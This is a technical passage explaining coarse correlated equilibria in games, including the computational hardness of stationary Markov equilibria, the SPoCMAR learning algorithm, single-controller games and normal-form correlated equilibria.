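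In a known two-player game, one can find a CCE that avoids dominated actions by deleting such actions until no dominated ones remain, then solving for a CCE of the remaining game. The result is also a CCE of the original game, because no deleted action can be the best deviation against an opponent who uses only the remaining actions.

If the payoffs are unknown, Wang and colleagues first look for one pair of rationalizable actions. They start anywhere and repeatedly replace each player's action with its best reply to the other's. Starting from (2,2) in the table, one replacement gives (1,1). Each replacement survives at least one more round of elimination than the action it answers. They then learn an equilibrium with a version of multiplicative weights. For $N$ players, payoffs between 0 and 1 and up to $L$ rounds of elimination, the method needs about

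$$\frac{LNA}{\Delta^2}+\frac{NA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds of play, where $\Delta$ is the margin by which an action must be dominated to count. With two players, 10 actions each, one round of elimination and $\Delta=\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 4,000 rounds before constants and logarithms. Avoiding bad actions costs little here.

### What a CCE is still good for

As explained earlier, players who learn with low regret end up at a CCE. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds the converse: if the record of play is a CCE, neither player has any regret. Someone who knows only that two pricing algorithms have no regret can therefore conclude that their joint play is a CCE, but nothing more specific. Nash equilibria are hard to compute in games that are not zero-sum, so insisting on one would often mean having no guarantee.

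Correlation can also benefit both players. In Bach or Stravinsky, the shared coin gives each player 3/2, more than twice what they get from randomizing independently. The Nash equilibria where they always meet have the same total payoff, but one player gets only 1.

In some games, every CCE is reasonably good for the group. Suppose each player incurs a cost, and let $C(s)$ be the total cost of an outcome $s$. Given an alternative outcome $o$, add up the cost each player would incur if it alone switched from its action in $s$ to its action in $o$. Roughgarden calls the game $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if this sum is at most $\lambda C(o)+\mu C(s)$ for every $s$ and $o$.

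Now let $o$ be the cheapest outcome and draw $s$ from a CCE. No player gains by committing to its action in $o$, so the expected total cost is at most the average of that sum. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[C(s)]\le\lambda C(o)+\mu\,\mathbb E[C(s)],\qquad\text{so}\qquad\mathbb E[C(s)]\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(o),$$

provided $\mu<1$. In a congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, and each resource costs more the more players use it. If each road's cost is $ax+b$ for $x$ users, with $a$ and $b$ non-negative, the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. Every CCE then costs at most 5/2 times the minimum.

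Piliouras and colleagues criticize this kind of guarantee. If $b$ may be negative while every actual cost remains positive, the ratio has no upper limit, even with two players who have two actions each. They also show that the equilibria with the worst ratios are often unstable, so natural learning rules move away from them. The bound is useful where its assumptions hold, but a general Markov game need not be smooth.

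### Policies that change with time and policies that don't

Backward induction also finds a CCE of a general-sum game, but the joint policy it returns usually depends on the time step. In a discounted game with no last step, a stationary policy is more convenient because the players need only one distribution for each state. Every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has a stationary Nash equilibrium, which is also a stationary CCE.

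Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even approximately. The result holds even for two players who take turns, with a discount factor of 1/2.

In a turn-based game, only one player's action matters at each state, so there is nothing to correlate. Replacing a joint policy with the product of its marginals changes neither the course of play nor the payoff of any deviation. Every CCE of such a game is therefore effectively a Nash equilibrium, so to prove that a stationary CCE is hard to find, it's enough to prove that a stationary Nash equilibrium is hard to find.

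Finding an equilibrium would be easy with a fixed number of steps, because we could work backward from the last step, choosing the highest-value action for the player whose turn it is. With a stationary policy, this reasoning becomes circular. The best action at a state depends on later play, which may return to the same state, where the player must use the same probabilities again. The proof uses these loops to build a circuit. The probability of choosing action 1 at a state represents a value in the circuit, and small groups of states act as gates. Any stationary equilibrium must make all the gates work, and finding values that do this is PPAD-hard when the circuit contains loops.

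If no player may gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, whatever the starting state, the problem is PPAD-hard for some fixed $\varepsilon$. If the limit applies only to the average gain over the game's starting states, Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness for $\varepsilon$ proportional to $1/S$. They extend this to a fixed $\varepsilon$ under the PCP for PPAD conjecture.

If the game is unknown, the players can still learn a time-dependent CCE. V-learning returns a mixture that depends on the history, but SPoCMAR, an algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues, returns a joint policy that depends only on the current state and step. It learns backward from the last step, using previously learned policies to reach as many states as it can. At each state, the players run separate bandit learners while the policies for later steps stay fixed. The game at that state therefore doesn't change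 as they learn, and the frequencies of their joint actions form an approximate CCE of it. SPoCMAR assigns the highest possible value to states it cannot yet reach reliably, which gives the players a reason to try to reach them.

SPoCMAR was the first algorithm to learn a Markov CCE, in which play depends only on the current state and step, without needing a number of episodes exponential in the number of players. For two players it takes about $H^{10}S^3\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^3$ episodes. With 100 states, 10 steps, 10 actions per player and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this bound is $10^{20}$, compared with $10^{10}$ for the best V-learning bound. The exponential factor that SPoCMAR avoids is only $AB$ when there are two players, so estimating the whole game is likely to take fewer episodes.

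A policy that depends only on the state and step is easier to store, but the players still need shared randomness to correlate their actions during play. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that this is true of both stationary and time-dependent CCEs.

### One player controls the transitions

The turn-based proof left open whether correlation could make finding a stationary CCE easier when both players act at once. A natural test is a single-controller game, in which both players affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects the next state. Farina and colleagues proved in July 2026 that the problem is PPAD-complete in these games too.

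The new proof could not reuse the earlier argument. An existing algorithm efficiently finds a stationary Nash equilibrium in any single-controller game where the marginals of every CCE form a Nash equilibrium. A hard single-controller game must therefore have CCEs whose marginals do not form a Nash equilibrium, and proving that Nash equilibria are hard to find does not show that those CCEs are hard to find. The new proof therefore had to make a correlated policy solve the circuit directly.

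Each value in the circuit gets a state where both players choose 0 or 1. The other player earns 1 for matching the controller's action. The controller earns 1 when the other player chooses 1, whatever the controller does, so its own action matters only for where play goes next. Two conditions then make the circuit work:

- The controller must strongly prefer the action that leads to a clearly better next state. Otherwise it could gain by committing to that action.
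- The other player must follow the controller when the controller almost always makes the same choice. If the controller plays 1 with probability at least 15/16, the other player must play 1 with probability above 3/4.

To check the second condition, suppose the other player chose 1 with probability at most 3/4. However well the players' choices were correlated, that player could raise its chance of matching by at least 1/8 by always choosing 1 at this state. The discount factor is 1/16, and Farina and colleagues rescale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the immediate gain is at least $\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac18=\tfrac{15}{128}$. Future losses are at most 1/16, or 8/128. The player would therefore gain at least 7/128, which a sufficiently accurate CCE doesn't allow.

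A NOT gate shows how the two conditions work together. The controller chooses between returning to the input's state and moving to a final state worth 1/2. If the input is 0, the other player chooses 1 in the input's state at most a quarter of the time, and that state is worth at most 19/64 to the controller. The controller therefore moves to the final state by playing 1. The other player copies this, so the output is 1. If the input is 1, its state is worth at least 45/64, so the controller returns to it by playing 0, and the output is 0. Final states with other values produce the remaining gates.

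The argument uses only gains from independent deviations, so it does not restrict how the players correlate their actions. In an example from Farina and colleagues, the players choose (0,0) with probability 4/5 and (1,1) with probability 1/5 at one state, so they always match there, and the policy as a whole is an exact CCE. If they chose independently with the same marginals, they would match only 17/25 of the time, and one player could raise this to 4/5 by always choosing 0.

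Another difficulty arises when the CCE condition applies only on average over starting states, because a player's gain at a state where the gate fails could be offset by a loss at another state, as in the earlier example with the identical states X and Y. Farina and colleagues add a small reward for the controller when the actions differ. This reward lets the controller gain by choosing its action independently, with the same probabilities, if correlation hides the other player's incentive to deviate.

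The proof covers any tolerance below 1/65,536 at every state, with a discount factor of 1/16. A time-dependent policy easily achieves this accuracy. Rewards after the fifth step are worth at most $16^{-5}$, about one millionth, so it's enough to solve five steps by backward induction and let the players do anything afterwards. A stationary policy is hard to find because it must use a single distribution for each state that works at every visit.

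Single-controller games become easy again if the players can share a random number drawn at the start. Only the controller's policy affects how often play reaches each state, so both players can run efficient algorithms with low regret over their stationary policies. They then use the shared number to pick one training round and follow that round's policies throughout. The result is not a stationary joint policy in the sense above, because the same draw correlates the players' actions across states and visits. It also guarantees only that neither player gains by switching to another stationary policy. A player who remembers earlier play might work out which round was drawn and gain by deviating.

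### When players see the whole policy in advance

A CCE requires the players to commit to following their instructions before seeing them. This is reasonable when one program controls both players, but less so when a mediator instructs independent players. For example, if a traffic coordinator sent every vehicle a complete routing policy before departure, each vehicle could inspect its policy and reject it.

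In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) study normal-form correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a complete policy for each player and shows it to that player alone. No player can gain by changing any part of its policy, even after reading all of it. This requirement is stricter than that of a coarse correlated equilibrium, or of an equilibrium in which players see each recommendation only when they reach the state it applies to.

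In one example, player 1 first chooses between stopping, for a payoff of 5/4, and entering a game of Bach or Stravinsky. If both players follow a shared coin in that game, player 1 gets 3/2 on average by entering, so it enters under backward induction. Entering and following the coin is an exact CCE, because player 1 would get only 5/4 by always stopping and at most 1 by entering without following the coin.

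But player 1's full policy also says which concert it will attend. If it says Bach, entering pays 2. If it says Stravinsky, entering pays only 1, so player 1 stops and takes 5/4. This raises its expected payoff from $3/2$ to

$$\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac54=\tfrac{13}8.$$

The average value of the later game was correct, but player 1 has information that makes the average irrelevant. The same would be true of any plan that sometimes sent the players to Stravinsky, so no exact normal-form correlated equilibrium of this game can send them there.

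Anagnostides and colleagues repair backward induction by requiring a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium at each state, in which each player expects the same payoff from following any recommendation they might receive. The coin fails this test in Bach or Stravinsky, since player 1 expects 2 after one recommendation and 1 after the other. A distribution that puts equal weight on (Bach, Bach), (Bach, Stravinsky) and (Stravinsky, Stravinsky) passes, since both players expect 1 after every recommendation. Player 1 would then stop and take 5/4. If the players instead always choose Bach, player 1 enters and gets 2.

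The mediator draws the recommendations at different states independently, so a player who reads its entire policy learns about the others' actions at a state only from its own recommendation there. That information doesn't change the payoff the player expects from obeying, so the values from backward induction remain correct.

To find such an equilibrium at one state, the algorithm tries possible constant payoffs $\ell_i$ for each player on a grid with spacing $\eta$. For each combination, it solves a linear program with the usual correlated equilibrium inequalities and the extra constraints

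$$\ell_i\,p_i(a)\;\le\;w_i(a)\;\le\;(\ell_i+\eta)\,p_i(a)\qquad\text{for every player }i\text{ and action }a.$$

Here $p_i(a)$ is the probability that the mediator recommends $a$ to player $i$, and $w_i(a)$ is the part of player $i$'s expected payoff that comes from those cases. At least one combination must work, because a Nash equilibrium satisfies the constant-payoff condition exactly. Errors add up to at most $H\eta$, so the algorithm uses $\eta=\varepsilon/H$.

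For $n$ players, the running time is

$$S\left(\frac{AH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(n)}$$

times a polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down the game, where $S$ counts the states at all steps and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. For two players this is polynomial in everything, including $1/\varepsilon$. With 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the grid has 101 values per player, so the algorithm solves at most 10,201 linear programs for each state and step. If there are 100 states at each of the 10 steps, that is about ten million programs, whereas an ordinary CCE needs only 1,000.

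The computation required grows quickly with the number of players, and this is hard to avoid if the recommendations at different states are independent. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem is then PPAD-hard for many players at a tolerance of order $1/n$, even with two steps and two actions per player at each state, and for three players if the tolerance is exponentially small. The algorithm requires the game as input and runs centrally, so it can't replace V-learning for players who have to learn from their own experience.
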